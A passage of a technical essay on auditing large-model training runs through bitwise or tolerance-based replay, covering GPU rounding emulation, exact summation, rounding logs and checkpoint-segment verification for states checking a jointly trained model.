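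BF16 is harder still, because each number has its own exponent and a product can have 16 significant bits. That leaves only eight of FP32's 24 bits to cover differences in exponent and the growth of the sum. Even if all the exponents were equal, the formula of Hayashi and colleagues would guarantee an exact sum for only 258 products. Work on BF16 models has gone back to controlling the order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs from the linear layers of a BF16 model on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Its method converts the weights to FP32 and uses ordinary fused multiply-adds instead of the matrix units' BF16 mode.

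Integers are a more promising alternative. Open-1B's 8-bit integer products are exact on any chip that can multiply such integers, but NVIDIA's B300 no longer has a fast instruction for this. Hayashi and colleagues show how to rebuild the exact product from FP4 multiplications. They split each integer into three small parts, multiply suitable combinations of the parts in six FP4 matrix products, and add up the results with fixed integer weights. This works for sums of up to 116,508 terms, and Open-1B's longest sums have 16,384. A chip without the original instruction can therefore still produce the original bits, but only because the original products involve no rounding.

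CertiSum's tests include no mixture-of-experts models. In principle, exact sums suit these models well, because identical routing probabilities send each token to the same experts in the replay as in the original run. But the 32-token blocks in an expert's weight gradients would have to be numbered in a way that doesn't depend on how many GPUs the tokens came from. The sum that combines the experts' outputs would also have to be exact or use a fixed order.

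Whatever the format, the original cluster has to use the method from the first step that anyone might want to replay. CertiSum changes the blocks, the attention formula and the final roundings, so a replay with it would not match an ordinary MXFP4 run, let alone a BF16 one. A member state whose partners have already trained the model in the usual way would have to reproduce the original run's roundings.

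## Third view: leave the run alone and imitate the original hardware

Supporters of this view would let the original cluster train at full speed with its usual software and leave the extra work to the checker. Modern chips rarely round at random, so someone who knows the inputs, chip type, software and layout can nearly always use different hardware to compute the exact bits the original chip returned. A member state could do this even if it had no say in how its partners trained the model, as long as the partners kept good records.

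The two main tools date from 2026. Badash and colleagues want customers of cloud companies to be able to check the training they pay for. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is concerned with agreements between rival states, and regards layout-dependent rounding as an advantage. Each configuration leaves its own pattern of rounding errors, so the exact bits of the result can expose an operator who misreports the batch size or the software. Software that gives the same result in every layout removes that evidence.

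### Finding out how a matrix unit adds

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, works out a matrix unit's rules from test inputs on which different designs would return different results. The first test checks which terms the unit adds together before it adds the rest. Hawkeye picks a group of terms and gives them values of about a million in magnitude that sum to zero, and it gives every other term a value of about a millionth. If the unit adds the group first, the large values cancel before the small ones are added, and the result is the same as if the group had contained only zeros. Otherwise, some of the small values are lost when the unit adds them to the large ones.

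The program tries every possible group. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, the only group of several terms that passed was the running total together with the first eight of 16 products. The test thus shows that the A100 handles products in blocks of eight, and it likewise shows that the H100 uses blocks of 16.

The next tests feed in the products 1 and −1 together with a very small third product. The first two cancel, so the result is whatever the unit kept of the third.

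| Third product | Result on Ampere | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ | Fewer than 24 fraction bits |
| 2⁻²⁵ | 0 | More than 24 fraction bits, or rounding up |
| −2⁻²⁵ | 0 | Rounding down |
| 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶ | 0 | Rounding to the nearest value, which would give 2⁻²⁴ |

The only rule left is that the unit drops the extra digits. Similar tests cover subnormals, overflow and the final conversion to FP32.

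Badash and colleagues turned the results into a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 blocks and exactly reproduced products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Each of these large products took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, compared with less than a millisecond on an A100. They argue that an auditor can accept a slow method because the computation has to be repeated only once.

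The paper also says that the checker needs to know only which GPU did the work. This holds for its tests, in which purpose-built kernels passed the blocks to the matrix unit in a known order. In an ordinary training run, NVIDIA's library sets that order, so the checker has to know the order too.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

Cankaya built an emulator, a program that imitates the GPU on a CPU, for the entire forward pass of a language model. It uses the models by Xie and colleagues and by Khattak and Mikaitis for the matrix units. Cankaya spent most of the remaining effort on the operations around those units.

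NVIDIA does not publish the chip's tables for fast exponentials, so Cankaya ran the base-2 exponential on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4 GB table. Cankaya did the same for reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. One GPU of the original type is enough to fill these tables, and the checker doesn't need it afterwards.

The emulator also copies the points at which the GPU rounds a result to BF16 before writing it to memory, and some of the changes NVIDIA's compiler makes to the arithmetic. In attention, for example, the compiler merges the rescaling of a running sum with the next addition into one fused multiply-add. In the normalization step, it replaces a division with multiplication by a reciprocal.

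A checker also needs to know which kernel the original run used for each matrix multiplication. CUTLASS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, is open source, so a checker can read the order of addition in the code. But PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the kernels it picks for different matrix shapes. A checker can instead use a cuBLAS interface to look up the kernel for each shape in advance and save the results. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only a few megabytes. Every kernel that the emulator handles follows one of four orders of addition.

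The catalogue matters. On an L40 GPU, an emulator that assumed CUTLASS's order differed from ordinary PyTorch in 71% of the outputs of one matrix product for a 256-token passage, and in 38% for 8,000 tokens. The differences were typically only one or two units in the last place, but any difference fails a bitwise check.

The tests used Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model. When the GPU ran CUTLASS kernels, the emulator reproduced every number in the feed-forward blocks on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also reproduced all 71 million numbers that Cankaya recorded in an attention block on an A100 for a 4,000-token passage. The emulator matched the complete model on an A100 as well, but only for passages of 32 and 250 tokens.

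With cuBLAS and the catalogue, the emulator matched on the A100 and L40S at every length tested. On the H100 it failed for passages of 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the outputs of one matrix product differed. For those passages, cuBLAS had used a kernel from the nvjet family, whose order of addition NVIDIA does not disclose. Cankaya considers this an edge case because the mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens and above.

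A checker who has a chip closely related to the original may not need an emulator. In Cankaya's tests, an H100 and an H200 produced identical activations for the same passage, but an A40 and an A100 did not, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

### Opening a closed library

Cankaya suggested that outsiders could work out the nvjet kernels from test inputs, as researchers had done for the matrix units. Three months later, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reported doing this for cuBLAS's matrix multiplication as a whole.

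The method again relies on large numbers that cancel. In one example, a sum has 576 terms, all zero except for 2⁻¹⁵ in position 0 and the pair 1024 and −1024 somewhere further along. The small number is too small to survive an FP32 addition to 1024. The experimenters move the pair along one position at a time and watch the result:

| Position of 1024 (−1024 comes next) | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
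| 1 to 191 | 0 | 1024 is in the same part of the sum as the small number and swallows it |
| 192 to 382 | 2⁻¹⁵ | The pair cancels within the second part |
| 383 | 0 | The pair straddles a boundary, so its halves meet the small number when the parts are combined |
| 384 onwards | 2⁻¹⁵ | The pair cancels within the third part |

So cuBLAS cuts this sum into three parts of 192 terms. The team used many such experiments to rebuild the library's kernels in Triton, then compared them with the originals on a GB300, using 110,813 random matrix shapes and ten sets of inputs for each. The results matched bit for bit on all but 60 shapes, where a bug in cuBLAS leaves out the end of a very long sum. A replay of a run that hit this bug would have to reproduce it, because computing the sum correctly would give a mismatch.

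The rebuilt kernels also match cuBLAS on the GB200 and H100. For large matrix products on the GB300, they reach 56–93% of its speed, so imitation can be fast if the checker's matrix units behave like the original ones. A member state with other chips would have to combine the recovered order with a simulated matrix unit. For attention, the paper describes the order only theoretically.

### What the original cluster has to record

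Cankaya lists five facts that make inference repeatable if no kernel uses atomic additions. The last column of the table adds what a training run would need.

| Fact | Why it matters | Additional records for training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chip model | It determines how the matrix units and special functions round | Which chips did which part, if the cluster was mixed |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | Every operation depends on them | Optimizer averages, data order and random seeds |
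| Parallelism layout | It determines which sums the cluster splits | Gradient buckets, and the order in which each collective added |
| Software versions and custom kernels | They determine the order of addition within a chip | Driver version and the results of autotuning |
| Batch size in each forward pass | It changes the matrix shapes and so the choice of kernel | Number and size of the micro-batches |

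The driver is on the list because it sometimes does the last stage of compilation when a program starts. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* warns that a driver update can therefore change the bits even if the program hasn't changed.

For collectives, the cluster has to log what NCCL did as well as the settings. In one case at ByteDance, the loss drifted on only one type of server. Zhou and colleagues traced the drift to NCCL, which had built a different tree for that server's network. Engineers had needed three days to find the cause by hand.

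These records are much smaller than the checkpoints, and writing them should barely slow the run. But they are hard to reconstruct later, so a joint project should log them automatically from the first step.

### An earlier method: sharing the rounding decisions

Before detailed models of the matrix units were available, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to round away the differences between chips (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). The trainer and the checker both compute in FP64 and round to FP32 after each layer. Chips disagree only in the last digits of an FP64 result, so both parties usually get the same FP32 number.

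Occasionally a result lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers that the narrower format can hold, and then a tiny difference in the result can change which one it rounds to. The paper illustrates this with FP32 totals rounded to FP16. The sum of 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 is about 23.3828132. The nearest FP16 numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the sum is just above their midpoint, 23.3828125.

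| Order of addition | FP32 total | Rounded to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628132) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628132 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The second total falls exactly on the boundary, and the rule for ties rounds it down, so a difference of 0.000002 grows to about 0.016.

To prevent this, the trainer keeps a log of rounding directions. If the trainer had the first total, it records "up". The checker has the second total and would otherwise round down, but it follows the log and also gets 23.390625.

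The log must leave out results that are very close to a number the format can hold. Suppose the trainer gets 23.3750001 and the checker gets 23.3749999. Both round to 23.375, so they already agree. But the trainer rounded down, and a checker told to round down would get 23.359375, the next FP16 number below. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the result is further than a set threshold from the rounded value.

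Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The final weights were identical for every pairing of trainer and checker. When they rounded without the log, the weights drifted apart.

The checker needed the log for only 20–25 values per step, but nobody could predict which ones, so the trainer had to store an entry for every output of every layer. After compression, the log took up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2, with 512 tokens in a step. At the same rate per token, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would have required about 16 petabytes of logs, and probably more because its layers are larger than GPT-2's. Training also took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

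A dishonest trainer could also falsify some entries. With n results near a boundary, the trainer could choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models that would all pass. Srivastava and colleagues reply that these models differ only in a few roundings and all come from the agreed data and code, so the trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor. They leave a full analysis for later.

The earlier logging method required the trainer to switch to FP64, so it still changed the run. Srivastava and Boneh later co-wrote the Hawkeye paper, which lists that method's storage requirements as a drawback. An exact simulation of the chip needs no log because it reproduces the original rounding. Logs might still help with operations that nobody has simulated.

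### Imitating many GPUs with a few

A checker also has to imitate the original layout, which is fairly easy for data parallelism. *EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a training job move between different numbers of GPUs. The job always has the same number of logical workers, say four. If only two GPUs are free, each runs two workers in turn, much as Open-1B's audit software runs 48.

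While one worker uses the GPU, the server's main memory holds the other workers' gradients. The workers share one copy of the weights and optimizer averages, which stays unchanged until every worker has finished. Each worker keeps its own random-number state and a fixed place in the all-reduce.

PyTorch regroups gradients into buckets after the first step, based on the order in which they arrived, and a restart on other GPUs can change this grouping. EasyScale saves the grouping in the checkpoint and restores it before training continues. Li and colleagues designed the system to produce the same bits as an uninterrupted run on four V100 GPUs. They tested it on eight models, moving each from four V100s to two, and then to one V100 and two older P100s.

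EasyScale kept training results bitwise identical across different numbers of GPUs with almost no loss of speed. To do the same when mixing V100s and P100s, Li and colleagues had to rewrite some kernels and force both chips to use the same library algorithms, which slowed some image models considerably. The original run also had to use these kernels, so this part of EasyScale belongs with the first view.

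The same idea should work for tensor parallelism. If eight GPUs shared a matrix product, one GPU can compute the eight partial products in turn, round each to the format in which the original GPUs exchanged them, and add them in the order the collective used. The checker needs enough memory for one piece at a time, plus the partial results. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a training run.

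The simulator mode in ByteDance's OpGuard does only part of what this approach requires, because it replaces the split products with undivided ones. To get the same bits as a run without tensor parallelism, Zhou and colleagues also had to align less obvious details, including the random numbers and the size of the vocabulary, which training software pads with unused entries to divide it evenly among the GPUs. A member state would have to copy these details from the original run and also reproduce the split sums.

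### What is missing for training

None of these projects has imitated a complete training step of a large language model from an unmodified cluster. Cankaya's emulator covers only the forward pass, and Badash and colleagues have not yet connected their simulator to a model. They say attention and other higher-level operations need more reverse engineering, and they list distributed training as future work.

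The existing models of the matrix units apply to the matrix products in the backward pass, which are the same kind of operation as those in the forward pass. The other kernels are harder to emulate because some of them use atomic additions, whose order depends on chance, and an emulator cannot recover that order if nobody recorded it. Cankaya points out that FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, uses atomic additions for gradients in parts of its backward pass on the H100, and that some normalization kernels do the same.

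Cankaya replies that deterministic alternatives exist and that developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to debug. FlashAttention-3 has a setting that makes the competing parts of the chip take turns. DeepSeek-V4's backward pass gives every multiprocessor its own place to store a subtotal, then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. This is a reasonable answer if the run used such kernels. If it didn't, the trainer has to change something after all, though much less than switching to Open-1B's arithmetic would require.

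Collectives have had less attention. Gensyn's engineers did not match NCCL's output bit for bit on a single device and wrote their own collectives instead. A checker with a full record of the rings, trees and chunks NCCL used should be able to do better, since the additions are ordinary.

The emulator also has not been extended to mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no operation in its forward pass that the emulator lacks. Choosing the experts, for instance, is a sorting problem and involves no rounding. Several of these models also gave identical results in repeated runs. But training adds the long gradient sums for each expert.

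So far, both the emulator and Hawkeye imitate only NVIDIA GPUs, so a member state can use them to check only runs done on those GPUs. The checking itself could in principle be done on AMD's GPUs or any other processor, because the simulations consist of integer arithmetic and table look-ups. Badash and colleagues have left a GPU version for later, however.

Cankaya expects the approach to carry over to runs on AMD chips because researchers have already modelled several generations of AMD's matrix units. Badash and colleagues believe their tests capture the basic design choices of any matrix unit. Each new chip would still need its own function tables, kernel catalogue and compiler rules. If a joint project trains on TPUs or Ascend chips, its members should arrange access to a few of those chips to run these tests themselves.

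## Fourth view: accept a replay that comes close

Supporters of the fourth view think a checker doesn't need to match every bit, which takes either special arithmetic in the original run or a detailed model of the original chips. They argue that if the record is accurate, a replay on different chips will differ from it only slightly over a short stretch of training, and that anyone can measure by how much. A member state could therefore run ordinary software on whatever chips it owns and accept the record if its result is close enough.

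### Replaying one segment at a time

The idea grew out of disputes over stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a model's real owner to prove they had trained it. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings and fingerprints of the data. A checker replays the k steps after one checkpoint and accepts any result within a set distance of the next saved checkpoint. The method was intended to work even on different hardware.

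Their measurements show why the checker replays short segments. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and repeated the run from the same starting weights. They measured error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. The error was about 0.001 when they replayed single steps and 0.955 when they replayed the whole run, which left the copy almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Starting each segment from a recorded checkpoint discards the differences that built up in earlier segments.

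However, this measure makes errors in short segments look small. One step covers only a tiny part of the distance between two unrelated models, so an error of 0.001 could still be large compared with the step itself.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used a better yardstick, which they took from follow-up work on proof-of-learning. They wanted a trainer to be able to prove which data went into a model, and one of their reasons was that countries may not trust each other's claims about AI systems. Their measure divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. Let w₀ be the recorded weights at the start of a segment, w the recorded weights at the end and w′ the checker's own result. The reproduction error is

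r = ‖w′ − w‖ / ½(‖w′ − w₀‖ + ‖w − w₀‖)

and the segment is reproducible if

Pr(r < ε) > 1 − p

The test includes a probability because hardware noise can make honest replays differ from one another. ε is the tolerance, and p limits the share of honest replays that the test may wrongly reject.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (1.00, 2.00). In the record, they end at (1.30, 2.40), 0.5 away from where they started.

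| Checker's result | Distance from the record | Average movement | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.303, 2.396) | 0.005 | 0.499 | 0.01 |
| (1.36, 2.32) | 0.1 | 0.491 | 0.20 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the first replay passes and the second fails.

Dividing by the movement matters most late in training, when the learning rate is low and the weights hardly move. If an honest segment moves them by only 0.005, a fixed limit of 0.01 on the distance would accept a record in which no training took place. But the ratio for that record is 2, the highest possible value.

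Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They repeated honest segments, measured the distances between the results, and used those distances to guide the tolerance. They note that the checker needs hardware powerful enough to retrain a segment but doesn't need to reproduce the results bit for bit.

### Checking a GPU's work on an ordinary processor

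*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to much larger models. It presents AFTUNE, a system built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The company trains on NVIDIA GPUs, and the check runs on an Intel processor, inside a secure enclave that protects the computation from the company's own software. Two brands of GPU probably have more in common than a GPU and an Intel processor do.

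The enclave in their tests has only 16 GB of memory, too little for a whole model, so AFTUNE cuts the run into blocks. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, one block might cover four layers for eight steps. The cluster records the activations and gradients that cross the block's edges at every step, and the weights and optimizer averages at its start and end. The enclave first compares hashes, to make sure that nobody has changed the stored numbers. It then recomputes the block and accepts each result y′ if

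‖y′ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where y is the recorded value and τ a tolerance that depends on the number format. Because every block starts from recorded values, a rounding difference in one layer can't spread further than the edge of its block. Jin and colleagues found that the errors grew when they put more layers or more steps into a block.

A member state could copy this design with two changes. First, if it doesn't trust the original cluster, it would need stored weights from both ends of every block it might want to check. AFTUNE can save space by storing the weights only at some of the block edges and having the company recompute the rest on demand, but the recomputed weights must match the recorded hashes bit for bit, which requires the original hardware and software.

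The second change is that AFTUNE divides the difference between the recorded and replayed weights by the size of the weights, instead of by how far training moved them. Fine-tuning moves weights very little, so if weights with a norm of 100 move by 0.01 during a block, a record that left out the training would be off by only 0.01%. AFTUNE also compares activations and gradients, which don't have this weakness, but Choi and colleagues' ratio is the better choice for the weights themselves.

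### Ways to set the tolerance

The most direct method is to run the same honest computation on several types of chip and record the differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, did this for every operation in a model, using 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU. For each operation, they measured the size of the differences between pairs of chips at fixed percentiles. They set the limit at each percentile to three times the highest value seen, as a safety margin. These limits rejected no honest runs in tests with 1,000 inputs.

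*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker who repeats training steps on an RTX 4090, sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ and makes that the limit. If an honest trainer used a V100, the error could reach 10⁻⁶ and the checker would reject a genuine record. To set its tolerance, a member state therefore needs honest results from the original type of chip as well as its own. It should rent or borrow a few chips of the original type elsewhere, because whoever runs the suspect cluster would benefit from a wide tolerance.

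A limit can also come from rounding theory, without any test runs. If a chip adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ one after another and rounds to the nearest value each time, the error of the total is at most

γ · Σ|xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for FP32. For 4,096 terms, γ is about 0.00024. This assumes that every rounding goes the wrong way. If the roundings are independent and average out to zero, the errors partly cancel, and Yao and colleagues use a limit of roughly 4u√n, or 0.000015, which should hold more than 99.9% of the time.

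The theoretical limits are loose. In language models, many positive and negative terms cancel, so Σ|xᵢ| can be far larger than the total. For Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues calculated typical limits of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², but the differences they measured were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

The theory also assumes rounding to nearest, but the matrix units of the A100 and H100 drop the extra digits. A single error can therefore be twice as large, and the errors in a sum of positive numbers are all in the same direction. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using FP32 with the matrix units' reduced-precision mode switched off. For ordinary BF16 training, someone would have to derive new limits from the published models of each chip.

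*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a third way, which needs only one type of chip. TTrace looks for bugs in distributed training software by running one step on many GPUs and comparing it with the same step on a single device. To estimate how much the results would differ without a bug, it runs the single-device version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. How strongly the later layers magnify these changes depends mainly on the model, so the gap between the two runs is a fair estimate of the difference that rounding on another machine would cause. A member state could make this estimate before it has any of the original chips.

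Jiang and colleagues support the method with a proof that, in a newly initialized transformer (the usual design for language models), the expected error in the activations grows only in proportion to the number of layers. For gradients, the bound is proportional to C raised to the power of the number of layers the gradient has passed back through, where C should be close to 1. Over 100 layers, C = 1.01 gives a factor of 2.7, but C = 1.1 gives almost 14,000. The proof doesn't cover trained models, so a state replaying a step from the middle of a run would have to repeat the estimate with the weights from that point.

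### Measured differences between honest runs

The studies measure different things, so the rows of this table are not directly comparable.

| Source | What changed | Format | Typical or largest honest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suliman and colleagues | Nothing; one training step of a small image model repeated on the same GPU | FP32 | 10⁻⁸ (distance between weights) |
| Suliman and colleagues | RTX 4090 to V100, same model | FP32 | 10⁻⁷ |
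| Suliman and colleagues | RTX 4090 to V100, deterministic mode | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Suliman and colleagues | One step repeated in mixed precision, same model | BF16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Yao and colleagues | Four types of NVIDIA GPU, single operations of Qwen3-8B | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Jiang and colleagues | One GPU to tensor parallelism, one training step | BF16 | About one BF16 rounding error, or under 1% of each tensor's size |

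Deterministic mode removed the error on the same GPU but increased it between the two GPUs, probably because it forces each chip to use particular kernels, and these happened to differ more between the two chips than the usual kernels do.

The distances in the first four rows depend on how far a step moves the weights. Suliman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so a gradient with a norm of 1 would move the weights by 0.01. The FP32 difference between the two GPUs would then be about 0.001% of that movement, and the BF16 difference about 0.7%.

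These results support the claim that honest runs differ only slightly over one step, even when the layout changes. But the largest model in the table has eight billion weights, none of the comparisons involves AMD's or Google's chips, and Yao and colleagues tested only the forward pass. They expect their method to extend to training and to TPUs, but with new measurements for each combination of hardware and software.

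### Why one tolerance does not fit everything

In Suliman and colleagues' tests, moving from FP32 to BF16 increased the error by up to several thousand times. Most runs mix formats, so a limit wide enough for the BF16 parts would be useless for the FP32 ones. Jin and colleagues found a similar problem when checking finished models. In BF16, activations differed so much even without cheating that no useful limit was possible, while in FP32 the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

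Rounding differences also accumulate from layer to layer, so a limit that suits the first layer may be too strict for the fiftieth. A single ratio for the whole model can also hide a problem in a small layer. Suppose one large matrix moves by 10 during a segment with no error, while a small layer moves by 0.1 and is wrong by 0.1. The small layer's error is as large as its movement, but r for the whole model is only about 0.01. TTrace and TAO therefore set a separate limit for each tensor (a block of numbers such as a weight matrix) or operation.

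Mixture-of-experts models need an additional measure, because no tolerance on the scores helps once a tiny difference has sent a token to another expert. Yao and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on a rule for choosing between options whose scores are nearly equal. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since two scores can be just close enough to count as a tie on one machine and too far apart on the other. It would probably be safer for the original cluster to record which experts it chose. The replay could then follow that record and check only that each choice was reasonable given the replay's own scores.

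### The objection that closeness is ambiguous

Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance reject the use of tolerances in debugging because they consider numerical closeness "inherently ambiguous". They point out that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in a model's output scores but may indicate a serious bug if it appears in a normalization constant. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but also hides real faults, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

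In a training run on about a thousand GPUs, a faulty kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows of the embedding table. The first time this happened, the loss at the next step was off by 0.00001, on a value between 4 and 5. No sensible tolerance on the loss would have caught the error, and engineers later spent five days looking for the cause without success.

Comparing individual tensors partly solves this problem. The bugs that Jiang and colleagues examined in detail produced errors about 100 times larger than normal rounding error in the affected tensors, even though one of them took 4,000 steps to change the loss by 3%. A few bad rows in a huge table might still barely change an average, which is a reason to check the largest differences too, as TAO does.

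Zhou and colleagues can require identical bits because they control both runs. Suliman and colleagues describe a similar dispute among researchers who study forged training records, some of whom accept only zero error. Suliman and colleagues agree that zero error is possible with the original hardware and software, but consider it unrealistic without them. A member state that ran ordinary software on another maker's chips would probably find a mismatch in the first large matrix product of every step and learn nothing from it.

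The state can also use an approximate test to decide where to spend effort on an exact one. Choi and colleagues do something like this with two cheap tests that cover every segment. One looks for unusually large jumps in the weights between checkpoints. The other uses the fact that a model does better on passages it has just seen. For a passage d, it computes

M = average loss on unseen passages − loss on d

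which should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. Sampling 1% of the data is enough, and costs about 1.3% as much as the training run. The checker then retrains the segments that look suspicious. In their protocol the retraining is approximate as well, but a member state could use an exact replay there, on a few borrowed chips of the original type.

A tolerance can narrow the search further. Under TAO, two parties who disagree about a result split the computation into parts, find the first part whose output is outside the tolerance, and split that part again. For Qwen3-8B, thirteen rounds of halving lead to a single operation. If that operation is a matrix product, the state could then check it exactly with a simulator like Hawkeye.

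Exact tests chosen in this way can find only what the low-compute tests flag. The memorization test, for example, can't detect extra passages that the trainer never disclosed, because the checker doesn't know which passages to try. So the state would also have to replay some segments picked at random.

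## Fifth view: replay only on the same kind of cluster

Engineers who need to repeat a large training run usually do it on the original machines, or on machines as similar as they can find. Supporters of the fifth view want to make this a rule for audits. They accept that fixed orders, exact sums and emulation can work in a test, but doubt that any of them will work across everything a large run depends on. They therefore think a member state that wants a bitwise match should obtain matching hardware and software instead of trying to get identical results from different machines.

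### Why one component can spoil the match

The objection appears most clearly in a reader's comment on Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which proposes a way for rival states to check each other's data centres, partly by rerunning samples of their work. The commenter replied that exact replay depends on every part of the software, including the framework, the math libraries, the collectives, the compiler's autotuning, every custom kernel and the whole data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version, outsiders cannot repair vendors' closed code, and any update can silently change the bits. The commenter described "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" in which operators would have to freeze all of this software or retest it after every change.

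The more components a run depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will have changed by the time of a replay. As a rough example, suppose a run depends on 300 components and each has a 1% chance per year of an update that changes its bits. If the updates are independent, someone who replays the run a year later with current software has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding all 300 unchanged.

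ByteDance's debugging records contain failures at many of these levels. The table shows some cases in which Zhou and colleagues used OpGuard to find the cause. The times in the last column are the engineers' own estimates.

| Part | What went wrong | Search by hand | Search with OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointing | Resuming the run overwrote a step variable in the optimizer | 3 days | 5 minutes |
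| Settings | Engineers had left a deterministic flag unset for a backward kernel | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| PyTorch kernel | The gradient of the embedding table depended on the timing of threads | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Custom attention kernel | The code lacked a barrier to make threads wait for each other | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| Moving activations off the GPU | The code misused the GPU's work queues | 2 days | 20 minutes |

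The PyTorch bug that corrupted the embedding table was seven years old, and the kernel is still in use. The bug depended on rare patterns of tokens and appeared shortly after step 3,080 in one run and around step 1,535 in a later one. A member state with an identical cluster could therefore get a mismatch from an honest run.

Cankaya replied to the commenter that determinism is normal, at least for inference, that anyone can test this by repeating a run, and that developers want determinism anyway. Cankaya thinks that a checker needs to know little more than the order of the additions, and that disclosing this order reveals almost none of a developer's secrets.

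The commenter conceded the point about inference but maintained that training is harder to verify, because it isn't deterministic by default and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. The commenter therefore saw no easy way to check a sample. Cankaya had already told another reader that verifying inference and verifying training are "different beasts", and advised starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

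A checker with a recorded state can replay a single step, so the point about sampling is overstated. The point about defaults is stronger, because many backward kernels use atomic additions.

A joint project also has an easier task than the one the commenter describes, because the partners only need to freeze the software for one run and keep a copy, rather than cover every run on a whole fleet permanently. The commenter also expects developers to move serious work to unmonitored machines if monitoring slows them down. That is less of a concern when several governments have agreed on the run and paid for the cluster.

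Freezing still takes discipline because a run can last for months and engineers will want to fix bugs in the meantime, so the record has to include the software version that produced each step. The data pipeline needs the same care because PyTorch's Zephon prepares the text while the model trains, and a change to the data recipe would change the batches. A simpler safeguard is to save the finished sequence of tokens. For Open-1B's 400 billion tokens, this would take about 1.6 TB at four bytes each, which fits on one large drive. To compare two pipelines that prepare data differently, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend starting both runs from data that one pipeline has already processed.

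### How production teams repeat their runs

PaLM, a large language model that Google presented in 2022, is an early example of exact replay in production. Its engineers could resume training from any checkpoint and get identical bits. Google used its own chips and much of its own software, which helped. Zhou and colleagues note that Google had to constrain the entire hardware and software stack to get exact replay, and that such control is rare elsewhere. They consider bitwise determinism fragile on clusters with several GPU generations, drivers and compilers, where one library upgrade can break it.

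Developers with NVIDIA hardware can now get a similar guarantee from Megatron Core's deterministic mode, as long as they rerun the same configuration. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeating reinforcement-learning experiments bit for bit, shows how many parts of the software must be configured. Users uninstall FlashAttention-3, choose a particular attention library for generating text, and turn on deterministic modes in both the generating and training programs. They also need the settings for collectives and libraries that NVIDIA recommends for Megatron. The guide's example trains a model with only half a billion weights.

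ByteDance's engineers apply similar controls before they compare runs. They rule out comparing runs that use different collective trees, so a member state whose network leads NCCL to build a different tree would have to correct this before a comparison would be meaningful. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls and allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ instead, OpGuard located only 10 of 20 bugs at the same operation as before. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, it located 7.

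But the same paper contains the best evidence against a strict version of the fifth view. Zhou and colleagues found that they could match far more runs than they had expected, including some several code changes apart and some using different training frameworks, such as DeepSpeed and ByteDance's own. The two runs may use different kernels and merge operations differently, but they must use the same number formats, formulas and order of addition in the collectives. A new software version can therefore break a match, as the commenter warned, but it often doesn't.

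Zhou and colleagues tested OpGuard on nine pairs of runs, three from production and six from open-source projects. The setups within a pair were either identical or differed in settings, library version or framework. OpGuard matched the runs in all nine pairs up to the operation where the first real difference was expected. The matches covered only part of each run, because the engineers had chosen pairs in which something eventually went wrong.

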